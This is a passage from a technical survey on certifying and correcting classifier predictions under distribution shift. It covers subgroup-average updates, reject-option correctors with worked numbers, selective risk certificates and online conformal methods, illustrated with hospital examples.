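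A change in how labels depend on the records is a more basic problem. In the conditional-shift hospital, source and target records have the same distribution, so every critic disagrees with the base rule equally often on both. The bound then allows no rise in error beyond the sampling term, but the error rate rises from 20% to 30%. *ODD* (2025) adds a term to the bound for labelling functions that differ between source and target, but its value can't be determined from unlabelled records.

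These results concern the error of a fixed classifier. A hospital could also compute the bound for a corrected classifier, but as with the certified bound for retrieval, a smaller bound wouldn't prove that the correction reduced the error.

### Updating from subgroup averages

Hospitals that can't share individual records may still publish averages, such as the mean age and disease rate of men and of women. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, use such averages in a method called SAGE. The averages include outcomes, so the method isn't label-free. SAGE changes the predictor's parameters, so it is a post-hoc correction only when that predictor is itself a recalibration map, such as the two-parameter curve of Platt scaling.

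SAGE takes one step from the source-trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-\gamma\,\hat H^{-1}\hat\Psi .$$

Here $\hat\Psi$ estimates the slope of the target risk at $\hat\theta$, and $\hat H$ is the curvature of the source risk. SAGE estimates the slope without target records. It fits a linear regression on source data to predict each example's contribution to the slope from its subgroup, inputs and outcome, then multiplies the regression coefficients by the differences between target and source averages. In the simplest case, the predictor is a single number, the mean outcome, and the update moves it a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from the source mean to the target mean.

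The right fraction depends on how far to trust each mean, and this is where the random-shift model comes in. It divides the possible examples into $m$ regions that are equally probable at the target, then multiplies the probability of each by an independent random weight $W$ with mean 1 to get the source (after rescaling). Both the inputs and the labels given inputs can change, but in no systematic direction. The shift then acts like extra sampling noise, and the variance of a source average around the target's true mean is proportional to $1/n_P+\tau^2$, where $\tau^2=\mathrm{Var}(W)/m$. More source data doesn't reduce $\tau^2$. The best step size is

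$$\gamma^*=\frac{1/n_P+\tau^2}{1/n_P+\tau^2+1/n_Q},$$

with $n_Q$ the number of patients behind the target averages.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler prove that any fixed step between 0 and $2\gamma^*$ gives a lower mean excess risk than the source-trained predictor, where excess risk is risk above the lowest achievable at the target. The mean is over random shifts as well as random samples. The other methods here have no guarantee relative to the source-trained predictor. However, this result holds only in the limit as $m$ and both sample sizes grow in proportion, and there is no finite-sample bound.

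For the single-number predictor, let $n_P=1{,}000$, $n_Q=100$ and $\tau^2=0.009$. Then the best step is $\gamma^*=0.5$, which halves the expected excess risk. Ignoring the shift would give a step of 0.09, which reduces the expected excess risk by about 17%. A full step wouldn't reduce it at all. Entropy balancing, which reweights source examples until their averages match the target's, is equivalent to a full step in large samples. These reductions are averages over possible shifts, so they don't guarantee an improvement for a single hospital, which faces only one shift. If the errors of the two means are normal, even the best step makes the prediction worse about 35% of the time.

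The hospital doesn't know $\tau^2$ either. SAGE estimates it from how much the source and target averages differ beyond what sampling would explain. This estimate is reliable only with many separate averages. With five averages and no shift, the quantity that should equal 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The risk theorem also covers only fixed steps, so it doesn't apply when the step is estimated.

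The same averages provide a partial check of the model. Under a random shift, the standardised differences should look normally distributed with a variance above 1, and sales records from ten stores roughly fit this pattern. In forecasting demand at those stores, SAGE was nearly as accurate as using a step size chosen with the test data.

Both the check and the correction can miss a systematic change. In Afrin and Shihab's example with swapped frequencies, the average score and the average outcome are the same at the source and the target, so SAGE would leave the forecasts unchanged if it had only those two averages. Separate disease rates for high and low scorers would reveal the swap.

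## Correctors that reject predictions

An accept-or-reject corrector only decides which of the base predictor's outputs to release. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes such a corrector as an external device that separates situations with a high risk of error from the rest. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for a corrector that needs only a few dozen or a few hundred known errors.

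### A cut-off set from known errors

The corrector treats each predicted class separately. For class $j$ it works as follows:

1. Take the calibration examples that the base predictor assigns to class $j$, and separate the $M_+$ right answers from the $M_-$ wrong ones.
2. Reduce each example's features, such as the outputs of a hidden layer, to a single number that tends to be lower for errors. The function that does this is the projection.
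3. Set the cut-off at the lowest value that has at least a share $\Delta$ of the known errors at or below it.
4. Reject a new prediction of class $j$ if its number is at or below the cut-off.

For a new example from the same distribution, Tyukin's group proves that

$$\Pr(\text{reject}\mid \text{predicted } j,\ \text{wrong}) \ge \max_{\varepsilon}\,(\Delta-\varepsilon)\big(1-2e^{-2M_-\varepsilon^2}\big),$$

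$$\Pr(\text{accept}\mid \text{predicted } j,\ \text{right}) \ge 1-\min_{\varepsilon}\big(r+\varepsilon+2e^{-2M_+\varepsilon^2}\big),$$

where $r$ is the share of known right answers that the cut-off rejects. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With $M$ independent draws, the observed share at or below a cut-off differs from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$, at any cut-off whatever, with probability at most $2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. Because this covers all cut-offs at once, the data may choose the cut-off. The base predictor, the features and the projection must not depend on the calibration set.

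The probabilities are averages over calibration sets, so these are expected-risk guarantees. The ranking argument for split conformal prediction gives a better bound of the same kind. If the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of $M_-$ known errors, a new error falls at or below it with probability at least $k/(M_-+1)$. With 64 known errors and $k = 52$, the bound is 80%, compared with 61% from the theorem.

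### The pottery test

Tyukin and colleagues tried the corrector on a network that assigns photographs of broken Roman pottery to one of five vessel forms. They used 3,540 labelled images to build the corrector and 887 to test it. The base predictor was right on about 42% of the test images. The corrector accepted 157 of its predictions, and 49 of those were wrong.

| Predicted form | Known errors | Limit on share of errors accepted | Share accepted in the test | Error rate before | Error rate among accepted |
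|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 19% | 12% | about 36% | 19% |
| 2 | 53 | 43% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| 3 | 64 | 39% | 58% | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 1,562 | 9% | 4% | 70% | 53% |
| 5 | 45 | 46% | 73% | 29% | 26% |

The error rate fell for every form, but the corrector also rejected about 71% of the correct predictions. About 64% of the rejected predictions were wrong, so rejecting them is worthwhile overall if handing an image to an expert is less than 0.64 times as bad as making a mistake.

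For forms 3 and 5, the share of errors accepted was well above the theoretical limit. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors in the test, only 12 for form 3 and 15 for form 5. If the true shares were exactly at their limits, results this high would occur about 14% of the time for form 3 and 3% for form 5, so chance is a fair explanation for form 3 but a weaker one for form 5.

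Another likely cause is that they fitted the projection on the same images they used to set the cut-off, because labelled data were scarce. The theorem requires different images for the two steps. A projection fitted to 45 known errors will usually separate those errors from correct predictions better than it separates new ones.

By construction, the cut-offs for forms 3 and 5 should accept 19% and 22% of the known errors, but the paper reports 33% and 40%. The corrector tested therefore seems to have been more lenient than the algorithm described. Recomputing the limits from the reported rates gives about 52% and 62%, which are still below the test results.

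### Which bounds survive a label shift

With two classes, both bounds still hold under label shift. If the base predictor calls a patient diseased and is wrong, the patient must be healthy. Label shift doesn't change the distribution of healthy patients' records, so it doesn't change how often the corrector rejects these errors. The same reasoning applies to correct predictions of disease, which all come from diseased patients.

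With more classes, the bound on accepting right answers still holds, because a right answer of class $j$ always has true class $j$. The bound on rejecting errors can fail. The errors are now a mixture of several true classes, and the rejection rate is

$$\sum_{k\ne j}\pi_k\,r_{jk},\qquad \pi_k\propto q_k\Pr(\text{predicted } j\mid \text{true class } k),$$

where $r_{jk}$ is the rejection rate for patients of class $k$ whom the base predictor assigns to class $j$, and $q_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ at the target.

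Suppose the corrector rejects 95% of the errors from one disease and 35% of the errors from another, and the first disease accounts for 90% of all errors. The overall rejection rate is 89%. If the second disease becomes nine times as common relative to the first, each accounts for half of the errors and the overall rate falls to 65%. A cut-off strict enough for every true class separately would prevent this, but setting it requires enough known errors for each pair of true and predicted classes. In the pottery data, the 45 known errors for form 5 are spread over four true forms.

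Neither bound says how often an accepted answer is wrong. Let $a_-$ be the share of errors the corrector accepts and $a_+$ the share of right answers it accepts. Within one predicted class, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of error if accepted} = \frac{a_-}{a_+}\times\text{odds of error before}.$$

At the invented source hospital, 20% of high scorers are healthy, so the base rule of calling every high scorer diseased is wrong for 20% of them. With $a_- = 0.2$ and $a_+ = 0.8$, the error rate among accepted predictions is 5.9%. At the label-shift target, half of the high scorers are healthy, and the same $a_-$ and $a_+$ give an error rate of 20% among accepted predictions.

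The formula also guarantees that the corrector lowers the error rate for a predicted class whenever $a_-$ is below $a_+$ for that class. With two classes, this remains true under any label shift. For pottery form 5, the limits would have been 46% for $a_-$ and 61% for $a_+$ if the theorem's conditions had held. The error rate over all accepted predictions can still rise if the corrector accepts mostly predictions of an error-prone class.

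### The error rate among accepted answers

Write $A = 1$ if the rule accepts a case and $A = 0$ otherwise. The risk among accepted cases is

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,L]}{\mathbb{E}[A]} .$$

The proof for conformal risk control doesn't apply to correctors that reject predictions. A stricter cut-off may remove more right answers than wrong ones, so the risk doesn't always fall as the cut-off gets stricter. The risk's denominator also depends on the rejection rule, which depends on the calibration set.

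Suppose each hospital calibrates a rule on its own calibration set. Half of the hospitals get a rule that accepts 50% of cases with a 1% error rate, and the other half get one that accepts 1% of cases with a 40% error rate. The error rate among accepted cases is 20.5% when averaged over hospitals, but only 1.8% when averaged over all accepted cases, because the worse rule accepts so few. A hospital with the worse rule could learn little about its own error rate from a bound on the second average.

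High-probability guarantees avoid this ambiguity. If the cut-off is fixed and the loss is 0 or 1, the errors among the accepted calibration cases follow a binomial distribution, so the exact binomial calculation applies. Correcting for the number of candidate cut-offs, as in Learn then Test, makes it safe to choose among them.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) applied this method to small photographs in ten classes, with a base predictor that was wrong on 7.1% of test images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, a rule based on the spread of the predicted probabilities accepted 84.8% of images, and the predictor was wrong on 2.1% of those. Adding a distance in feature space reduced the share accepted to 80.6%. With 250 calibration images, rules that used this distance couldn't certify the limit. A network's internal features therefore don't always distinguish errors from correct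 predictions better than its stated confidence does. All these images came from the source distribution.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data a certificate needs. Suppose the error limit is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and the guarantee may fail with probability 5%. An 80% chance of passing the test then requires 179 accepted calibration cases. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

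### Certifying the error rate and the share answered together

A rule can meet a strict error limit by answering almost nobody. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore bound the risk and the share answered together. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, their method either returns no rule or returns one with

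$$R_{\text{acc}}\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[A]\ge\pi_{\min},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest share the user will accept.

They remove the random denominator by working with $Z = A(L-\alpha)$, whose mean is $\mathbb{E}[A]\,(R_{\text{acc}}-\alpha)$. If the rule accepts anyone, this mean is at most zero exactly when the risk is within the limit. Almeida and colleagues do the equivalent by giving everyone outside a group a loss of exactly $\alpha$. A rule passes if the average of $Z$ plus a margin for sampling error is at most zero, and a lower confidence bound on the share answered is at least $\pi_{\min}$. The loss must be bounded but needn't be monotone.

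The margin shrinks with the observed variance of $Z$, which is small when the rule accepts few cases because $Z$ is zero for every rejected case. For example, suppose there are 10,000 calibration cases, 35 candidate rules, $\delta = 0.05$ and a 10% limit, and a rule accepts 20% of cases with a 5% error rate among them. The mean of $Z$ is −0.010 and the margin is about 0.007, so the rule passes. It would fail with a Hoeffding margin, which ignores the variance and is about 0.018.

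For losses of 0 or 1, the exact binomial calculation is still better. It allows about 160 errors among the 2,000 accepted cases, compared with about 124 for the joint certificate. The joint certificate is more useful for graded losses. When the loss was the share of mislabelled pixels in an image, Yu and Liu could certify answers for 22 percentage points more of the images than with a Hoeffding bound. On another set of images, with a yes-or-no loss, they certified 4.3 points fewer.

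Yu and Liu also let the user assign a value to each answer and a penalty to each rejection. The average value of the rule they select is within a computable margin of the best among all the rules that pass. The base predictor is equivalent to a rule that accepts everything, so the comparison includes it only if it meets the error limit without rejections. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, and Yu and Liu claim no guarantee under shift.

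### When the target differs from the source

The total variation bound is much weaker for the error rate among accepted cases than for the share of cases rejected. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives the bound for the share rejected, which can rise by at most the distance $d$ between source and target. If the rule accepts a share $p$ of source cases, the error rate among accepted cases can rise by $d/p$. This worst case occurs when the shift replaces correct predictions that the rule accepts with wrong ones that it also accepts. With $d = 0.05$ and $p = 0.2$, the error rate can rise by 25 percentage points.

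Rejecting the least confident cases may even reduce accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of large models for satellite images under increasingly severe image corruption. The gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident 10% shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and turned negative for the most overconfident models.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study joint certificates under covariate shift. The user wants to answer at least a share $\beta$ of target cases with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. Their method either certifies a rule that meets both limits or refuses, and the chance of a false certificate is at most $\delta$. It tests the risk by weighting the source values of $A(L-\alpha)$ with the likelihood ratio. It estimates the share answered directly from unlabelled target records, without weights.

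The data required depend on how ambitious $\beta$ is. Let $\beta^*$ be the largest share that any rule could answer within the error limit, let $s = \beta^*-\beta$ be the slack, and let $\kappa$ be the amount by which the error probability of cases just inside $\beta^*$ exceeds $\alpha$. With known weights and a suitable list of candidate cut-offs, the method needs about

$$\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled source cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled target cases},$$

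ignoring constants and logarithms. For $\beta = 0.6$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, these are 6,000 and 60. Halving the slack multiplies both by four.

If the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data guarantees that a valid method will rarely refuse. Liu and colleagues prove that when $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ and the limit is at least 2, every valid method refuses at least half the time on some target with ample slack, whatever the sample size.

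A simple construction shows why. Suppose the inputs are divided into far more patches than there are records. The base predictor is right on one half of each patch and wrong on the other, and the target contains either only the halves where it is right or only the halves where it is wrong. Labelled source cases and target records almost never share a patch, so the data look the same in both cases, and a valid method must refuse in both.

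To make the problem solvable, the user can divide the inputs into strata in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each. The method then estimates one weight per stratum and adds an allowance for the estimation error. This allowance makes the method certify rules much less often. In simulations of 1,024 settings, it certified a rule in 583 with known weights and in only 8 with estimated ones. It issued no false certificates in either case. A plug-in rule that treated its estimates as exact certified every setting, but its failure rate was significantly above the permitted level in 662 of them.

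Liu and colleagues then calibrated the method on questions about Wikipedia articles and applied it to questions about news stories. They required answers to at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. The method refused in all 1,000 resamples for each of two language models. The labels for the news questions, which they used only afterwards, suggest that refusal was right, since at a 10% error rate the weaker model could have answered only about 5% of the questions and the stronger one about 21%. For the weaker model, the plug-in rule indicated success in 99.9% of resamples, but about 28% of the answers given were wrong.

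### Changed class frequencies and changed labels

Priye and colleagues compared two kinds of shift in a system that sorts users' requests by intent. The system answers only when the estimated reliability of its prediction is high enough. The target precision, which is the share of answers that are right, was 90%. They ran the experiment 30 times with each of five trained models.

The first test changed only the class frequencies, by increasing the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the system's intents. These requests made up 6.25% of the original calibration pool. When they made up 30% of requests, the precision of the uncorrected rule fell to 75.3%. Rejection sampling with the true class weights raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated by a classifier, the system answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%,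 below the target.

In this case, the bound on rejecting errors can fail when there are more than two classes. As out-of-scope requests become more common, they make up a larger share of the errors for each predicted intent, and a cut-off set on the old mixture may accept many of them.

In the second test, Priye and colleagues kept the requests the same but turned some confident right answers into errors. This is a conditional shift, so weights based on the inputs all equal 1 and can't correct for it. At 5% severity, recalibrating on new target labels gave 91.3% precision but roughly halved the share of requests answered, to 51.7%. At 10%, recalibration certified no rule in any repetition, so the system answered nothing.

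New labels help only if someone notices that they are needed. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 labelled checks only 11.3% of the time.

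## Corrections updated as labels arrive

If the true outcome becomes known soon after each prediction, a correction can be updated using its past errors. Its average error over time can then be bounded for any sequence of cases, without a likelihood ratio or a limit on the size of the shift. The fixed weights for drifting data described earlier gave a bound only if the rate of drift was known. The bounds here apply to the long-run average, so error can still be high in some weeks, and they cover only cases whose outcomes become known.

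### Adaptive conformal inference

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed target $\alpha$ in split conformal prediction with a level $\alpha_t$ that moves. The prediction set at time $t$ contains every label whose score is at or below the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of recent scores. After each outcome the level changes:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

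where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel if one set in ten misses.

The proof of the long-run guarantee takes three steps:

1. A level below 0 produces a set of all labels, which cannot miss, so the level rises. A level above 1 produces an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. No single change is as large as $\gamma$, so the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.
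2. Adding up the updates, the intermediate levels cancel and leave $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1 = \gamma\big(\alpha T - \sum_t \mathrm{err}_t\big)$.
3. Dividing by $\gamma T$ and using the limits from step 1 gives

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, or 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 after 10,000. The bound on excess misses is much tighter. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, points out that the level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, so there are at most $0.105/0.005 = 21$ more misses than intended. The total is therefore at most 121 misses in the first 1,000 patients and 1,021 in the first 10,000.

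A bad start can use up most of this allowance. Gibbs and Candès consider an idealised case in which the miss rate rises with the level in straight-line segments and the updates have no noise. If the level starts at 0.1 when the right level is 0.01, the first sets miss 18% of the time, the excess halves about every 150 patients, and the extra misses total 18.

The limit of 21 extra misses applies when counting starts from the first patient. A later stretch can have many more, because the level may have climbed during an easy period. Fang's bound for an arbitrary window allows about 201 extra misses at this step size, so for 1,000 patients in the middle of the sequence, a hospital is guaranteed only a miss rate below about 30%.

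### Other losses

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, apply the same update to any bounded loss. A parameter $\theta_t$ sets the size of the prediction set, and after a loss of $l_t$ it moves to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma(l_t - r),$$

where $r$ is the target risk. They assume that the set contains every label when $\theta$ is above some $M$ and is empty when $\theta$ is below some $m$, and that the loss is below $r$ for the full set and above $r$ for the empty one. For losses between 0 and $B$ and a start between $m$ and $M$, the telescoping argument puts the average loss within $(M-m+\gamma B)/(\gamma T)$ of $r$.

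The loss needn't be monotone between the two ends, unlike in conformal risk control, but the conditions at those ends can still exclude useful losses. For example, if the loss counts false alarms as well as missed conditions, the full list usually has a loss well above $r$, so the parameter could grow without limit.

A different problem arises when the loss is the share of a patient's conditions that the list omits, because healthy patients have no conditions to miss and their loss is always zero. Suppose $r = 0.1$ and 1,000 healthy patients arrive in a row. Each one lowers $\theta$ by $0.1\gamma$. If sick patients follow, each complete miss raises $\theta$ by $0.9\gamma$, so about 111 of them may get empty lists before $\theta$ returns to where it started. The average loss over all 1,111 patients is still 10%. Keeping $\theta$ at or above $m$ prevents this and preserves the upper limit on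 the average loss.

Feldman and colleagues tested their method on video from a car, where it predicted an interval for the distance at every pixel. The target was for 20% of the intervals to miss the true distance. Over 2,000 frames, 20.0% missed it, and the intervals were 18 metres wide on average.

### Constant and decaying steps

A large step gives a tighter long-run bound but makes the prediction sets less stable when the data distribution has not shifted. The table is for adaptive conformal inference with a 10% target miss rate. Its last column assumes independent draws from one distribution and enough past scores that the level equals the true miss rate. Under these assumptions, the variance of the level settles at $\gamma\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$.

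| Step size $\gamma$ | Guaranteed average miss rate, 1,000 steps | Guaranteed average miss rate, 10,000 steps | Standard deviation of the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0–20.1% | 1.0–11.0% | 0.7 points |
| 0.005 | 0–12.1% | 8.2–10.2% | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 8.1–10.3% | 9.8–10.0% | 4.7 points |

Calibrating once on 1,000 examples gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so on stable data the two larger steps are worse than not adapting.

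Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, let the step shrink. They update the score threshold directly, $q_{t+1} = q_t+\eta_t(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)$, and prove that for scores between 0 and $B$ and steps that never increase, the average miss rate is within

$$\frac{B+\eta_1}{\eta_T\,T}$$

of $\alpha$ on any sequence. With a constant step, they show that even on independent draws from one distribution, the true coverage is 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often (for rational $\alpha$). This sounds worse than it is. For adaptive conformal inference with $\gamma = 0.005$, getting from a level of 10% to an unlimited set takes 23 misses in a row, or a similar excess over a longer stretch.

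With steps proportional to $t^{-1/2-\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$, the threshold converges to the right quantile if the data are stable, the score function is fixed and the quantile is unique. However, the long-run bound is weaker than with a constant step. For $B = 1$ and $\eta_t = t^{-0.6}$, it is 12.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 5.0 after 10,000, compared with 2.1 and 0.21 for a constant step of 0.05. The correction also slows as the steps shrink. After 10,000 steps, $\eta_t$ is about 0.004, so raising the threshold by 0.2 takes at least 56 misses, compared with five for the constant step. A user who suspects a shift can reset the step to a larger value, and the theorem still gives a vanishing bound if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

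In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) examine how much of this trade-off is unavoidable. They start from the fact that the number of misses varies by chance even with perfect sets. If every set misses with probability exactly 10%, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 9.5 after 1,000 patients and 30 after 10,000. A constant step of 0.05 allows at most 3 misses above the expected number at any time. Whenever chance would produce more, the method has to widen sets that already had the correct miss probability.

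They require the average miss rate to stay within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of $\alpha$ on every sequence, and add up how far the true coverage is from $1-\alpha$ at each step when the data are in fact stable. The smallest total that any method can guarantee is of order

$$T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}.$$

Split conformal prediction has a total error of order $\sqrt T$, and a method can meet the long-run requirement up to $\beta = 1/2$ without a worse rate. Above $\beta = 1/2$ the rate must worsen, and at $\beta = 1$, which a constant step achieves, the average error per patient never shrinks. Decaying steps are also suboptimal. For $\beta = 1/2$ their total error is of order $T^{3/4}$, which for 10,000 patients is ten times $\sqrt T$, ignoring constants. Gui and colleagues reach the optimal rate by issuing ordinary split conformal sets and overriding them only when the long-run limit would otherwise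 be broken.

### Useless sets that meet the target

The rule mentioned earlier, which ignores the data and lists every label for 90% of patients and none for the rest, meets a long-run target exactly if every tenth list is empty. Its number of misses is then never more than one away from the target, which is a better guarantee than that of adaptive conformal inference, which allows 21 extra misses. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) both describe rules of this kind.

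Adaptive conformal inference becomes almost the same rule if the step is large enough. With $\gamma = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a hit raises the level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Suppose the level starts at 0.1. A hit raises it to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses, and then eight unlimited sets bring the level back to 0.1. If the first set misses instead, nine unlimited sets follow. Either way, exactly one of the ten patients is a miss, and only one gets a set that depends on the scores.

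Measuring regret exposes the flaw in these rules. The 2023 paper measures it with the quantile loss, the same penalty used in the quantile regression for overlapping groups. If scores can range from 0 to $D$ and every true score is $D/2$, a fixed threshold of $D/2$ has no loss, while the alternating rule loses $\alpha(1-\alpha)D = 0.09D$ per patient on average, so its regret keeps growing. But low regret isn't a substitute for coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that such regret measures often have no direct connection to the coverage of the set issued at a given time.

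### No bounded set is safe at every time

Hultberg and colleagues' method keeps the risk below its limit at every calibration size at once, but it assumes that the patient population doesn't change or that the likelihood ratio is known. Fang proves that without such knowledge, no method can do this with bounded sets.

Suppose a method predicts an interval for a number with no known limits, and the interval at time $t^*$ is always bounded. Then for some large enough $K$, the interval lies between $-K$ and $K$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Consider a second world that is identical until $t^*$, when the outcome is $K+1$. The method receives the same data in both worlds and issues the same interval, so in the second world it misses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A guarantee for every time would have to hold in both worlds, so the method can't have one. The same reasoning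 applies to a list of diagnoses, because the next patient could have a diagnosis that the list leaves out.

One such failure barely changes an average over many patients, so averages can still be controlled. Fang's method aims to ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the running average of the true miss probabilities stays at or below $\alpha$ at all times. This is stricter than limiting the observed misses, because a hospital may observe few misses by chance. The method runs adaptive conformal inference on the observed misses plus a margin for chance variation, and keeps a reserve for the misses that occur before it adapts. When the reserve runs out, the method issues a prediction set that includes every possible outcome.

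Any valid method must start with unlimited sets, because a single miss before patient $1/\alpha$ would push the running average above $\alpha$. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ this applies to the first 19 patients, but Fang's method gives unlimited sets to about the first 80 or 310, depending on the margin. In 500 simulated runs of 10,000 steps with two shifts, ordinary adaptive conformal inference exceeded the 5% limit at some point in almost every run. Fang's method never did, and with the margin that requires the most unlimited sets, its highest running average was typically 3.9%.

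A hospital might care more about its last 500 patients than about its whole history. Fang has a version for recent windows, which certifies a window by subtracting one running total from another. The margins on both totals keep growing, so with a window of fixed length, the method eventually has to issue unlimited sets at least 90% of the time for a 10% target.

### A running offset

The running offset for length-of-stay predictions follows the same pattern as adaptive conformal inference. For corrected predictions $\tilde f_t$, offsets $\theta_t$ and a step size of $\eta$, adding up the updates gives

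$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T (y_t-\tilde f_t) = \frac{\theta_{T+1}-\theta_1}{\eta T}.$$

The average error therefore approaches zero if and only if the offset grows more slowly than $T$. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and $\theta_1 = 0$, the offset is a weighted average of zero and the base predictor's past errors. If none of these errors exceeds $b$, neither does the offset, and the average bias is at most $b/(\eta T)$. With errors of up to ten days and $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.1 days after 1,000 patients and 0.01 days after 10,000, however the distribution shifts.

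Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani call the general property gradient equilibrium: the average slope of the losses, taken at the settings used at each step, tends to zero. For squared loss, the slope is the signed error, so the errors average to zero in the long run. For quantile loss, equilibrium means correct long-run coverage, so the threshold update for prediction sets is another case of the same method.

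They also keep a separate offset for each of several non-overlapping groups. The bound then holds for each group, with $T$ replaced by the number of patients in that group. In this example, it guarantees that the bias for a group of 100 patients is at most one day.

The argument assumes that the offset is unconstrained. If hospital policy limits it to one day and the base predictor is always two days short, the bias can't vanish. *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that equilibrium can be impossible even when the constraints are simple and change slowly, and characterises when it is still achievable.

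### Zero bias and low regret

Zero average bias says little about the size of the errors. Suppose the base predictor always says five days, the true stays alternate between three and seven, and the step size is $\eta = 1$:

| Patient | True stay | Offset | Corrected prediction | Error | Total error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 7 | −2 | 3 | +4 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | +2 | 7 | −4 | −2 |
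| 4 | 7 | −2 | 3 | +4 | +2 |

The total error never exceeds two days, so the average bias tends to zero. But the squared error is 16 from the second patient on, compared with 4 for the base predictor, which was already unbiased over each pair of patients. With a step of $\eta = 0.1$, the squared error is only about 11% higher than the base predictor's. The best fixed offset here is zero, so the correction's average regret in squared error is 12 at the larger step. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the bias but add up in the loss, so equilibrium doesn't imply low regret.

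Low regret doesn't imply equilibrium, because regret compares the correction with a single fixed offset. A correction that changes over time can beat that offset in one period by enough to make up for a bias in another. Suppose a base predictor is exactly right for 1,000 patients and then four days too low for the next 1,000. With a step size of $1/t$, the correction is the average of all past errors. Its mean squared error over the 2,000 patients is 4.0, the same as with the best fixed offset of two days, so its regret is practically zero, but its average bias is 1.4 days. A constant step of 0.1 gives an average bias of 0.02 days and a mean squared error of 0.04 on the same patients.

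The better step depends on whether the errors come from noise or from a lasting change, which a hospital doesn't know in advance. The $1/t$ step keeps it from doing much worse than the base predictor in squared error, while the constant step protects it against lasting bias.

Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, show how to convert any algorithm for one of these goals into an algorithm for the other with error of the same order, so the two goals are equally hard in that sense. The conversion uses Blackwell approachability, a classical problem in game theory in which a player steers the average of a series of payoffs towards a target set. It also gives equilibrium bounds that hold over every sub-interval of time, which is closer to what a hospital needs when it wants to know how its predictions performed last month.

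### Online Platt scaling

For probabilities, regret gives a direct comparison with the base predictor. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, correct a probability $p$ with the Platt curve

$$m^{a,b}(p) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

and update $a$ and $b$ after every outcome. The choice $a = 1$, $b = 0$ leaves every probability unchanged, so it plays the same part as a fixed offset of zero, and low regret limits how much worse than the base predictor the correction can be.

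Their measure is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 and at least ten cases, an update called the online Newton step satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(\text{corrected}_t) \le \min_{a^2+b^2\le B^2}\sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(m^{a,b}(f(x_t))\big) + 2(e^B+10B)\ln T + 1$$

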